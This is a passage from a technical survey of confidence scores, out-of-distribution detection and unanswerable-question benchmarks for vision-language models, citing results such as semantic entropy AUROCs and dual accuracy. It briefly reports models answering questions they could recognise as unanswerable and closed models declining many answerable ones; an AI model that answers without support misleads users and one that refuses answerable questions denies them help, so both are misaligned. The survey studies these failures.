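Semantic entropy is the classifier's entropy computed over groups of answers instead of labels. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives it formally from the classification measure. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues add a version that uses each group's share of the samples as its probability, so it needs no token probabilities. They found that it works about as well.

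Suppose a model answers a question about a piece of furniture ten times and says "sofa" four times, "couch" four times and "bench" twice. Over the strings, the entropy is

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.05$$

The maximum for three different strings is 1.10, so the model looks almost as uncertain as it could be. Once "sofa" and "couch" are in one group, the entropy is

$$-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

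Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so "sofa" and "bench" would both get 0.50. To score a particular answer, a detector can instead use the share of samples in that answer's group, which is 0.8 for "sofa" and 0.2 for "bench". This share is probably the closest free-text counterpart of MSP, since it gives one probability to each meaning.

Grouping helps a lot on text-only questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of datasets and models, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. These models are old and took no images, so the results are weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works on visual questions today.

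The entailment model can group answers wrongly. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 generated answers that they had labelled by hand for whether they meant the same. It was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question is when a television service launched, and the language model sometimes answers "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method puts these in different groups and flags a correct answer. The same can happen with "dog" and "golden retriever", because "golden retriever" implies "dog" but "dog" does not imply "golden retriever". An even split between them gives an entropy of 0.69, higher than in the sofa example, although both answers may be right. In a picture, "the man on the left" and "the man in the red shirt" may be the same person, but an entailment model that reads only text cannot detect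 this.

Some questions also have several right answers with different meanings. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random from that range would be right about three times out of four, yet its ten samples would nearly all differ, so their entropy would be close to its maximum. The same can happen with "What is on the table?" Captions are harder still because two good captions may mention different parts of the picture. For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into separate claims.

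Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model calls a wolf a husky in all ten samples, the entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the method as a way to find arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next.

### Asking the model whether its answer is right

In P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model first answers the question. It is then shown the question and its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to (A).

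This restores a fixed list of labels, with two labels of one token each. The score no longer falls just because an answer is long or has many synonyms. For a visual question, the program can keep the image in the prompt so the model can compare its answer with it again.

The results on text were mixed. Kadavath and colleagues tested text-only models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved them. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers for comparison also helped, but less for long answers such as computer code. The models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own, possibly because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

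In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy, even though its prompts included worked examples and semantic entropy used none. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so this average may understate how well it works with much stronger models.

### Reference images and examples of errors

TrustVLM compares a new image with the average of 16 labelled images of the predicted class. This works for classes such as "dog" and "seaplane" because each has a typical appearance, but it doesn't work for answers such as "yes", "three" and "on the left", which have none. The average of all photographs for which the right answer is "yes" would be meaningless, and the right answer for the same photograph can be "yes" to one question and "no" to another.

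A detector could instead retrieve reference images for each answer. It would turn the question and answer into a statement, search a large collection of photographs for captions similar to that statement, and compare the new image with the photographs it found. This is close to what TrustVLM does for a statement like "a golden retriever lying on a sofa", but the comparison is likely to be much less useful for "the dog is to the left of the chair", because two photographs of a dog and a chair will look similar whichever side the dog is on. The collection would also have to resemble the user's images, which retrieval alone does not ensure. TrustVLM's gain over MSP almost disappeared when its reference photographs came from a different kind of dataset.

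ViLU's approach is easier to adapt to free text, because it learns from examples of right and wrong predictions. A generative model can answer questions whose answers are known, a program can grade its answers, and a network can learn to predict the grades. Mushtaq and colleagues train such a network on the question, the answer, the token probabilities and the generative model's internal activations.

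The main risk, which ViLU already has with labels, is that the network may not work on new kinds of data. Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to predict, before it answers, whether it will get a question right. After training on trivia questions alone, its AUROC was 0.86 on other trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training data raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85. The size of the drop varies by task, since the version trained on trivia alone still reached 0.93 on arithmetic.

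### Unfamiliar images can still get right answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier cannot correctly label an image whose class is not on its list. An OOD detector therefore prevents an error whenever it rejects such an image.

When the output is free text, a model can answer correctly even if the image is out of distribution (OOD). Someone may photograph a machine that the model has never seen and ask what colour it is, and the model can correctly answer "yellow". The same is true if "OOD" refers to the style of the image. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the term for images with blur, noise or a painting style such as Van Gogh's, and its questions cover objects, counts, positions and attributes. A model can still correctly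 identify a bus painted in Van Gogh's style.

Suppose a system receives 1,000 items, 700 familiar and 300 unfamiliar, and answers 80% of the familiar ones correctly. An OOD detector identifies the unfamiliar items perfectly, and the system rejects them all. The table compares a classifier, which would get every unfamiliar image wrong, with a generative model that would answer 60% of the unfamiliar items correctly.

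| | Classifier | Generative model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the 700 familiar items | 560 | 560 |
| Right on the 300 unfamiliar items | 0 | 180 |
| Accuracy before rejection | 56% | 74% |
| Right answers lost through rejection | 0 | 180 |
| Errors caught | 300 of 440 | 120 of 260 |
| Accuracy on accepted items | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC for telling right from wrong | 0.84 | 0.61 |

(For the AUROC, all familiar items get one score and all unfamiliar items a lower one, and ties count as half.)

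With the generative model, the perfect OOD detector rejects more right answers than wrong ones and misses more than half of the errors. Accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, but the system answers only 70% of the questions. With a perfect error detector, it would answer 74% of them and make no mistakes.

Rejecting the unfamiliar items raises accuracy by their share of the data times the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar items, which here is 0.3 × 20 = 6 points. If a model is nearly as accurate on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, rejecting the unfamiliar ones barely raises accuracy. If it gets them all wrong, the situation is the same as in classification. So an OOD detector may still be useful for free text, but its AUROC for unfamiliar images is not evidence that it finds errors.

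Free-text output also makes it less clear what an OOD detector should compare an image with. MCM relies on the user's class names, and even the phrase "an unrelated object" in the detector that Lee and colleagues studied only makes sense relative to known classes. For an open-ended question, someone has to choose a reference set first, and that choice determines which images count as unfamiliar.

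Li and colleagues also warn against using uncertainty as a sign that an image is out of distribution. They show that ordinary classifiers can be uncertain about familiar but ambiguous images and confident about images of new classes. Their argument is about classifiers trained only on the known classes, but the distinction between uncertain and out-of-distribution seems just as important for free-text output. High semantic entropy means that the sampled answers disagree, which can easily happen when the question is vague and the photograph is ordinary.

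### Multiple-choice questions bring the list back

The classification scores are most likely to transfer to multiple-choice questions. The options form a fixed list, normally only one is right, and each has a letter that is usually a single token. A program can compute MSP or entropy from the probabilities of A, B, C and D exactly as it would for a classifier, without having to account for answer length or synonyms. Yes-or-no questions are the simplest case, with only two options, and *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* restricts answers to "yes" or "no" for this reason.

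Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest text-only models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. They call it crucial that the model sees the options before answering, because otherwise it may split its probability between two wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". According to Mushtaq and colleagues, most uncertainty methods for generative vision-language models treat open-ended questions as multiple-choice ones, so token-based scores have been tested relatively little on free text.

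Even with multiple-choice questions, some parts of the detectors don't carry over. The letter B stands for something different in every question, so it can't have a prototype, and TrustVLM would have to find reference images for the option's text instead. Kadavath and colleagues also note that the model only has to compare a few concrete options, which it can do without determining whether any of them is right. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. These were 2022 models, and newer ones may handle it better, but an MSP computed over four letters still can't show that none of the listed answers is right unless "none of the above" is one of the options.

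The bigger limit is that most real questions come without answer options. A blind person who photographs a tin and asks what is in it doesn't supply four possible answers. A program could write the options, but that would bring back the problems of a candidate list, which can contain synonyms and omit the correct answer. Rosenthal and colleagues found that removing the options can change how models rank by accuracy, and detectors could be just as sensitive to the format.

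## Can a detector recognise an image-question pair that is unfamiliar or unanswerable?

An image-question pair can be unfamiliar because the image or the question is of a new kind. It can also combine an ordinary image with an ordinary question that doesn't fit it, such as a question about a cat when the picture has no cat. What counts as familiar depends on the reference set.

### A benchmark with a clear reference set

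*Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Shi and Lee, 2024) tested 28 combinations of models and scores. Its reference set was VQAv2, which has over a million question-answer pairs about some 205,000 everyday photographs. The three answering models, BUTD, MCAN and X-VLM, date from 2017 to 2021. All three learned to answer questions from VQAv2, so it was fairly clear which inputs were familiar to them. This is no longer clear for current models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

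The unfamiliar items came from several sources. GQA has photographs like those in VQAv2, but its questions are computer-generated, more detailed and more often about relations such as "to the left of". Abstract Scenes has cartoons with questions much like VQAv2's. VizWiz, the set of questions from blind users, has many blurry or badly framed photographs. CLEVR has long computer-generated questions about rendered geometric shapes. QRPE pairs VQAv2 images with VQAv2 questions that mention something not in the image. Shi and Lee also made two mixed sets, one pairing VQAv2 images with random questions from the other datasets, and the other pairing VQAv2 questions with random images from those datasets.

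Each test used 50,000 items from VQAv2 and 50,000 from the other set. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the two sets, whether or not the model answers correctly.

The simplest score was MSP, the probability of the model's most likely answer. A second score used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item's embedding $z$ lies from the average of the reference set:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

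Here $\mu$ is the average embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a point 5 units from the average has a distance of 0.5 if it lies along the first direction and 5 if it lies along the second. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar item. The embedding can represent the image, the question or both.

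The attention score looks inside the answering model. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input with attention weights, which sum to 1 and determine how much each part contributes. The score takes the largest weight in each of the model's $n$ sets of weights $A_j$ and averages them:

$$\text{MAP}(q, i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max A_j(q, i)$$

In an invented example, one image region might get an attention weight of 0.85 when the question mentions a clearly visible cup, while four regions might get 0.25 each when nothing in the picture matches the question. The best version averages the scores for attention within the image, within the question and between the two.

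The image-to-question score comes from a separate model, which learned from VQAv2 to write questions about images. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the words of question $q$:

$$f(q, i) = p(q \mid i)^{1/|q|}$$

This is the inverse of perplexity, computed on the question instead of the answer. It is high when a VQAv2 contributor might have asked that question about the picture.

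The table gives the AUROC for each score. The first three use X-VLM, and the distance is for image embeddings.

| Unfamiliar set | What is new | MSP | Image distance | Attention | Image-to-question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VizWiz | image and question | 0.714 | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.729 |
| GQA | question | 0.583 | 0.442 | 0.880 | 0.884 |
| CLEVR | image and question | 0.670 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
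| Abstract Scenes | image | 0.656 | 0.999 | 0.562 | 0.755 |
| VQAv2 image, random other question | question and match | 0.605 | 0.500 | 0.998 | 0.956 |
| VQAv2 question, random other image | image and match | 0.549 | 0.732 | 0.630 | 0.792 |
| QRPE | match only | 0.726 | 0.592 | 0.652 | 0.620 |
| Average | | 0.644 | 0.746 | 0.811 | 0.817 |

MSP is a poor sign of unfamiliarity because it depends on how hard a question is, and unfamiliar questions are not always harder than familiar ones. Shi and Lee found that X-VLM was very confident on simple questions with few plausible answers, such as "Does the keyboard sit beside the mug?", and unsure when asked for a height, the time or an opinion. Using a more accurate model hardly improved detection. X-VLM answers 78% of VQAv2 questions correctly and BUTD 67%, but their average AUROCs with MSP are 0.644 and 0.629.

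How well the other scores work depends heavily on where the novelty is. Image distance is almost perfect for cartoons but worse than guessing on GQA, whose images are similar to VQAv2's. Using a joint embedding of image and question lowers the average to 0.688, possibly because merging the two obscures what is distinctive about each. Another method hides parts of an image, has a network fill them in, and treats a large error as a sign of novelty. Its AUROC on CLEVR was 0.016, which means it nearly always scored the unfamiliar images as less novel than the familiar ones, probably because CLEVR's plain grey backgrounds are very easy to fill in.

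On QRPE, where the question is about something absent, the order of the best scores reverses. MSP gets 0.726 with X-VLM and 0.739 with MCAN, while attention gets 0.652 and image-to-question 0.620. This is probably because the image-to-question model only estimates whether someone might ask the question about such a picture. "What colour is the cup?" is a natural question about a breakfast table even if there is no cup. The answering model needs to find the cup, and if it can't, it is less likely to give one colour a much higher probability than the others. Shi and Lee add that the models' confidence seems reasonable as long as both the image and the question are of a familiar kind.

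Six of the seven sets behind the 0.817 average contain images or questions from another dataset, which are much easier to detect. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the image-to-question score would work for someone whose photograph misses the object they are asking about.

Rejecting unfamiliar items would also discard right answers. X-VLM's accuracy falls from 78.4% on VQAv2 to 55.8% on GQA and 32.9% on CLEVR. A detector that rejected all of GQA would therefore discard more right answers than wrong ones. One that rejected all of CLEVR would discard about two wrong answers for each right one.

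### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

Current generative models are trained on a large part of the web, and their developers often don't publish the training data. VizWiz, GQA and CLEVR are public, so a current model's training data may well include all three. Calling them out of distribution would then mean only that they differ from VQAv2.

Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, argue that vision language models no longer have a clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data, but that two practical problems from OOD research remain. An image can be too unclear to classify, perhaps because of a faulty sensor, or it can fall outside the categories named in the prompt. Checking for either problem doesn't require knowing what data the model was trained on. Miyai and colleagues define OOD for CLIP in essentially the second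 way, with the prompt supplying the list of classes.

Wang and Nalisnick tested six generative models from 2024 and early 2025. They added a line to the prompt that allowed the model to answer "unknown". In the first test, the models sorted 3,000 ImageNet photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cat and truck, but 1,200 of the photographs belonged to none of the classes. Qwen2.5 72B answered "unknown" for 98.6% of those 1,200, and 97.6% of its "unknown" answers were correct. GPT-4o-mini did about as well, but Llama 3.2 11B answered "unknown" for only 71.8% of the 1,200.

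The second test used images of 1,000 heart recordings (ECGs), half of them normal and half abnormal, and 500 images of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all the random lines, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, so it must also have rejected nearly 900 of the real recordings. Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024, rejected 99.4% of the random lines, and 99.8% of its rejections were correct. A larger or newer model is evidently not always better at telling random lines from real recordings.

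The extra line allowing models to reject images also helped when the images were unclear. When Wang and Nalisnick added noise, blur and other corruptions to 1,000 photographs, the models classified the images they didn't reject much more accurately with the line than without it.

A rejection is a yes-or-no decision with no threshold to adjust, so Wang and Nalisnick also propose a continuous score called caption diversity. The model describes the image $n$ times with random sampling (20 times in their tests), and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding $e_i$. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of captions:

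$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

On everyday photographs, diversity rose as the corruption got worse, and it was higher for the images that the models rejected. But it stayed flat on 5,000 images of galaxies, however much human annotators disagreed about a galaxy's shape. Accuracy was lower on the ambiguous galaxies, and letting the models reject images barely improved it. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to detect the ambiguity.

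The galaxy result is a serious problem for OOD detection by uncertainty, because users would especially want a warning in a specialised field. In each test with a positive result, the prompt listed the classes, so these results show only that a generative model can classify images and reject those outside the list.

#### A definition based on weak associations

In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to define OOD without a list of known classes. They argue that nobody can verify which categories are missing from a web-scale training set, and that collecting very rare ones would reveal little about ordinary use. They instead look for instances of common objects that training has probably linked only weakly to their names. An object counts as OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the image or looks very different from its usual form.

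To find such objects, they took labelled images from two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and LVIS, and two sets of street scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, scored how well each labelled object matched its image. A model flagged the object if the score was below 0.05 or if some other category scored higher. The theoretical reason for using contrastive models is that, with ideal training, the score for image $x$ and description $c$ is

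$$f(x, c) = \tau \log \frac{p(x, c)}{p(x)\,p(c)} + b(x)$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the image and the description occur together than they would by chance. The term $b(x)$ depends only on the image, so it doesn't affect how descriptions of the same image rank. The image therefore supports a low-ranking description weakly.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Around 18,000 are "hard" (both models flagged the object) and 22,000 are "simple" (only one did). Each object comes with two questions, one asking whether the image contains the object and one asking whether the image does not contain it, so always answering "yes" is no better than guessing, which gives 50%.

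All ten models did much worse on the flagged objects. GPT-4o, the 2024 model, got 92.0% on ordinary items, 73.4% on simple ones and 65.1% on hard ones. An unspecified version of Gemini got 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, did better on the hard items (68.7%) than on the simple ones (64.7%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on hard items from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%.

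OODBench measures accuracy on difficult items, but it does not test whether a score could identify those items in advance. It would also be a poor test of some detectors. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to help choose the items, so a detector based on CLIP similarity would flag many of them for that reason alone. To some extent, "out of distribution" here means "hard for CLIP and BLIP-2", although the drop in accuracy shows that the items are hard for generative models too.

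#### A generative model can help a classifier

Some recent OOD detectors include a generative model, but this isn't evidence that they transfer to visual question answering or captioning. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-OOD, a method in which the generative model LLaVA suggests names for classes that are not on the user's list. For classes that look similar to the known ones, the program shows LLaVA a typical photograph of each known class. For very different classes, an image generator first draws a suggested outlier, and LLaVA uses the drawing to name a further class.

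CLIP then compares a new image with the $K$ known names and the $L$ suggested ones. The score is

$$S(x) = \max_{i \le K} p_i - 0.25 \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k$$

where the probabilities come from a softmax over all the names. An image that matches one of LLaVA's suggestions gets a lower score.

With lists of birds, cars, foods and pets as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 1.4%, compared with 5.8% for MCM. MaxLogit, the best simple score, got 1.6% without any suggestions, so the improvement over it was only 0.2 points. But LLaVA only writes class names, before the test images arrive. The detector still checks CLIP's label and looks for images outside a fixed list of classes. LLaVA never answers a question about a test image, so the experiment can't show whether the score would detect a wrong answer or a question that LLaVA should refuse.

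### Questions that have no answer

Unanswerable questions are the clearest equivalent in visual question answering of out-of-distribution (OOD) images in classification. Whether a question can be answered from an image doesn't depend on the model's training data. If someone asks what colour the cat is and the picture contains no cat, every colour is wrong, so rejecting the question always prevents an error. A classifier likewise always avoids an error by rejecting an image that belongs to none of its classes.

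Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, present their benchmark as an extension of OOD detection for this reason. They started with multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test for vision-language models, and made them unsolvable in three ways:

- They removed the right option (820 questions).
- They replaced the options with those of a random other question (919 questions).
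- They paired the question with a random image (356 questions).

Before shuffling the images, they left out questions that have an answer for any picture, such as "How many dogs are there?", where the answer can be zero. They also removed options such as "None of these options are correct" from the original questions.

A model could do well on unsolvable questions by refusing everything, so Miyai and colleagues measure dual accuracy. The model gets a point only if it answers the original question correctly and declines the altered, unsolvable version. Its dual accuracy therefore can't be much higher than its accuracy on the original questions. When the program repeats a question with the options in a different order, the model has to succeed every time.

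They tried three prompts: one with no hint that a question might be unsolvable, one with an extra option such as "None of the above", and one with an instruction to choose such an answer if nothing else fits. The table gives the results for three of the seven models.

| Change to the question | Model | Accuracy on originals | Dual accuracy, no hint | With extra option | With instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
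| Right option removed | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Right option removed | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Right option removed | GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |
| Random image | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 31.7% |
| Random image | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 80.9% | 53.4% | 50.6% | 72.5% |
| Random image | GPT-4V | 75.3% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 57.9% |

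Without a hint, LLaVA-1.5 almost never declined, even when the image had nothing to do with the question. Offering "None of the above" as a hint helped LLaVA-1.5 a great deal, but made LLaVA-NeXT-34B much worse when the right option was missing. Instructions could also make models decline ordinary questions.

Fine-tuning also helped. Miyai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-34B on 10,000 questions, 40% of them unsolvable. Its dual accuracy on questions with the correct option missing rose from 53.2% to 63.8%, still about 20 points below its accuracy on the original questions.

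The models in these tests are old, but researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Dr. No* (2026). The benchmark's main limitation for free text is its multiple-choice format. MoHoBench, a newer benchmark, has more than 12,000 free-text questions that cannot be answered from the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses it to study how instructions and training affect refusals and the reasons models give for them.

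All these tests examine what the model writes. A refusal is a detector with one fixed threshold, so a user who wants fewer mistakes, or fewer refusals, can only adjust it by changing the prompt. Miyai and colleagues leave scores with an adjustable threshold to future work. In their survey, they suggest the perplexity of the response as a possible score for unsolvable questions.

#### Confidence scores on unanswerable questions

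Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested several such scores on MM-AQA, a benchmark of 553 questions based on university-level science exams and 1,526 about long documents. Nearly half of each set is unanswerable. They made questions unanswerable by changing what the answer depended on. They masked or blurred part of an image, hid a page, changed numbers in a table, inserted a contradictory caption, or rewrote the question to ask for information that wasn't there. Two vision-language models checked each altered question, and people reviewed the disagreements and a sample of the rest.

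The models answering the questions were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the smaller Qwen 2.5-32B-VL. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 declined only 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, Claude declined 1.2% and Qwen declined 4.0%. On the document questions, they declined 2.0%, 17.0% and 3.6%, respectively.

When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more of the unanswerable questions: 41.7% of those in the exam set and 71.2% of those in the document set. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one to three points. The model could evidently recognise many of the unanswerable questions, but had answered them anyway without that prompt.

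Madhusudhan and colleagues compare scores using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. Their version also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as errors. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, except for MSP, which uses Qwen because it needs token probabilities.

| Method | MCC, exam questions | MCC, documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
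| Confidence from 1 to 5, stated by the model | 0.113 | 0.368 |
| Reasoning about the evidence before answering | 0.334 | 0.284 |
| Majority among ten sampled answers | −0.109 | 0.083 |
| P(True) | 0.111 | 0.119 |
| MSP | 0.000 | 0.000 |

MSP failed completely. Its best threshold rejected every question. On QRPE, MSP was the best of the four scores compared, but the two results don't directly contradict each other, because QRPE's questions were simple and of exactly the kind that the answering models had trained on. On a difficult exam, a model can also be unsure about an answerable question. This may also explain why agreement among ten samples did worse than guessing on exam questions.

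Even these figures somewhat overstate performance, because Madhusudhan and colleagues chose the thresholds for stated confidence, P(True) and MSP on the test questions themselves. The best threshold for stated confidence was 1 on exam questions and 4 on documents, so a threshold chosen on one kind of material would give very different results on the other.

Having a second model call check the answer led to many more refusals but far fewer correct answers. When one instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered and another checked the answer, the system declined 83% to 92% of the unanswerable exam questions, depending on the prompt. But it correctly answered only 36% to 39% of the answerable ones, compared with about 60% for a single instance. Allowing up to three rounds of checking didn't help.

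How often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer depended on the kind of change. With step-by-step reasoning and the stronger prompt, it declined 78.5% of exam questions that were faulty, for example because they referred to things that didn't exist, but only 26.2% of those where masking or cropping had removed the visual evidence. On documents, it declined 86.4% when the evidence had been removed and 37.6% when a contradictory statement had been added. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models decline when the problem is obvious from the structure of the input, and otherwise try to answer with whatever evidence is left.

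#### Detectors can learn shortcuts

If problems in the text are easier to notice, a detector that uses only the question can score well on a benchmark and appear to compare the question with the image. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested for this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the text of each question without the image and training a small network on the model's internal activations to predict whether the question was answerable. The network was right 90.2% of the time on the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. The questions with swapped options probably explain part of this result, because the mismatch is obvious without the image when, for example, a question about the weather has four celebrities' names as its options.

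He and Chen then built VAD-R, a benchmark of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. They removed questions whose text revealed whether they were answerable, and the same kind of text-only network then scored 48.2%, no better than guessing. Without a hint, eight open models declined to answer an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, and three closed models declined 16.3%. When asked directly whether each question was answerable, the open models identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, but the closed models also called almost a third of the answerable questions unanswerable.

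A model's activations contain information about whether a question is answerable, even when the model goes on to answer it. Using prompts that asked the model to judge answerability, He and Chen separately averaged the activations for answerable and unanswerable questions, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored new questions by how far their activations lay along this direction. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.900 when computed from activations just before the model began an ordinary answer.

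They then trained the model to make this decision explicitly before it answers, using a method called Rep2Act. The table compares the AUROC of Rep2Act and semantic entropy, both with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Rep2Act's training data came from VAD-R and included no examples from the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Rep2Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAD-R | 0.694 | 0.930 |
| TUBench | 0.535 | 0.572 |
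| UNK-VQA | 0.513 | 0.577 |

Like ViLU in classification, Rep2Act loses most of its advantage on data that differs from its training examples, even though the task is still to tell whether a question can be answered from an image. Its AUROC there is below 0.6, which is close to guessing, and its lead over semantic entropy shrinks from 0.24 to between 0.04 and 0.06. He and Chen describe it as generalising effectively because it still does better than the other methods of its size.

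## Do general-purpose confidence scores find wrong answers to visual questions?

A general-purpose confidence score uses only the model's output, such as its token probabilities or a set of sampled answers, so it works the same way with or without an image. In most tests on visual questions, these scores rank right answers above wrong ones more often than not, but most AUROCs are between 0.6 and 0.8. Small networks that learn from examples of a model's errors do better, at least on questions like those in their training data.

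### Selective question answering before 2025

*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) tested whether four older models could avoid mistakes by declining to answer some questions. These models pick each answer from a long fixed list, so MSP works as it does in classification.

The study compared MSP with Selector, a small network that predicts how accurate an answer is from the answering model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined and the answer. Selector was trained on 86,000 VQAv2 questions that the answering model had not trained on. The table gives the coverage at four levels of risk for CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models, which answers 70% of the questions correctly.

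| Score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% |
| MSP after calibration | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 82.5% |
| Selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfect detector | 65.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

Selector more than doubles the number of questions the model can answer when users tolerate one error in a hundred answers, but it is still 50 points short of a perfect detector at that error rate. It makes almost no difference when users tolerate one error in five answers.

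Selector needs information about both the image and the question. Versions that used only one of them could answer at most 0.02% of the questions at 1% risk. Predicting the partial credit an answer would earn, instead of just whether it was right, raised coverage from 6.5% to 12.9% in a separate test. Whitehead and colleagues say Selector may also be able to learn to allow for synonyms, which lower MSP by splitting the probability among them.

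They also proposed a measure called effective reliability. An answer that is at least partly right scores its accuracy, a completely wrong answer has a penalty subtracted, and declining to answer scores zero. With a penalty of 100, CLIP-ViL scores −2,163 if it answers everything, 2.8 if it uses MSP to decide when to decline, and 8.0 if it uses Selector. With a perfect detector, it would score 70.0, the same as its accuracy.

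#### Harder questions from another dataset

All of these questions came from one dataset. In *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023) drew one question in ten from AdVQA instead. People wrote the AdVQA questions to be hard for models trained on VQAv2, but the photographs are of the same kind as those in VQAv2.

Dancette and colleagues also changed how the selector learns. A model does unusually well on its own training questions, so its answers to them are a poor guide to the errors it will make later. They therefore divided the training data into ten parts and trained ten extra models, each on nine of the parts. Each extra model answered the questions in the part it had not seen, and the selector learned to predict which of these answers were right.

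The table shows what happened to OFA-Large, a model from 2022 that generates text but can only produce answers from a fixed list.

| Test questions | Score | Coverage at 1% risk | Effective reliability, penalty of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAv2 only | MSP | 16.3% | 6.3 |
| VQAv2 only | Selector | 32.9% | 18.8 |
| 10% from AdVQA | MSP | 1.3% | −2.5 |
| 10% from AdVQA | Selector | 25.4% | 10.3 |

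Replacing a tenth of the VQAv2 questions with AdVQA questions almost eliminated MSP's coverage at 1% risk. Its score was negative because the threshold, set on VQAv2 questions alone, was too low for the mixture. Declining every question would have scored higher. Selector lost much less, but when two thirds of the questions came from AdVQA, it could answer only about 10% of all questions at 5% risk, and MSP could answer less than 2%.

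In one of the few direct tests of whether out-of-distribution (OOD) scores help find wrong answers, Dancette and colleagues also gave the selector an OOD score as an extra input. Coverage at 1% risk hardly changed. It was 19.1% without an OOD score, 19.9% with one based on the nearest familiar examples, and 19.0% with another. Adding questions from two other datasets to the selector's training data made coverage slightly worse. AdVQA is a difficult test for an OOD score because its photographs are familiar, so a score might help more when the images are new as well.

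#### Asking the question in other ways

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, found a similar drop with a version of the 2022 model BLIP trained on VQAv2. When the model declined the 40% of VQAv2 questions where its answers had the lowest confidence, almost no errors remained. On AdVQA and OK-VQA, about 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong after it declined half of the questions. This happened on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, because many right answers had low confidence, and on AdVQA because many wrong answers had high confidence.

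Their alternative checks whether the answer stays the same when the question changes:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. A second, smaller model receives the image and that answer, and writes several questions that should lead to the same answer.
3. The first model answers the new questions.
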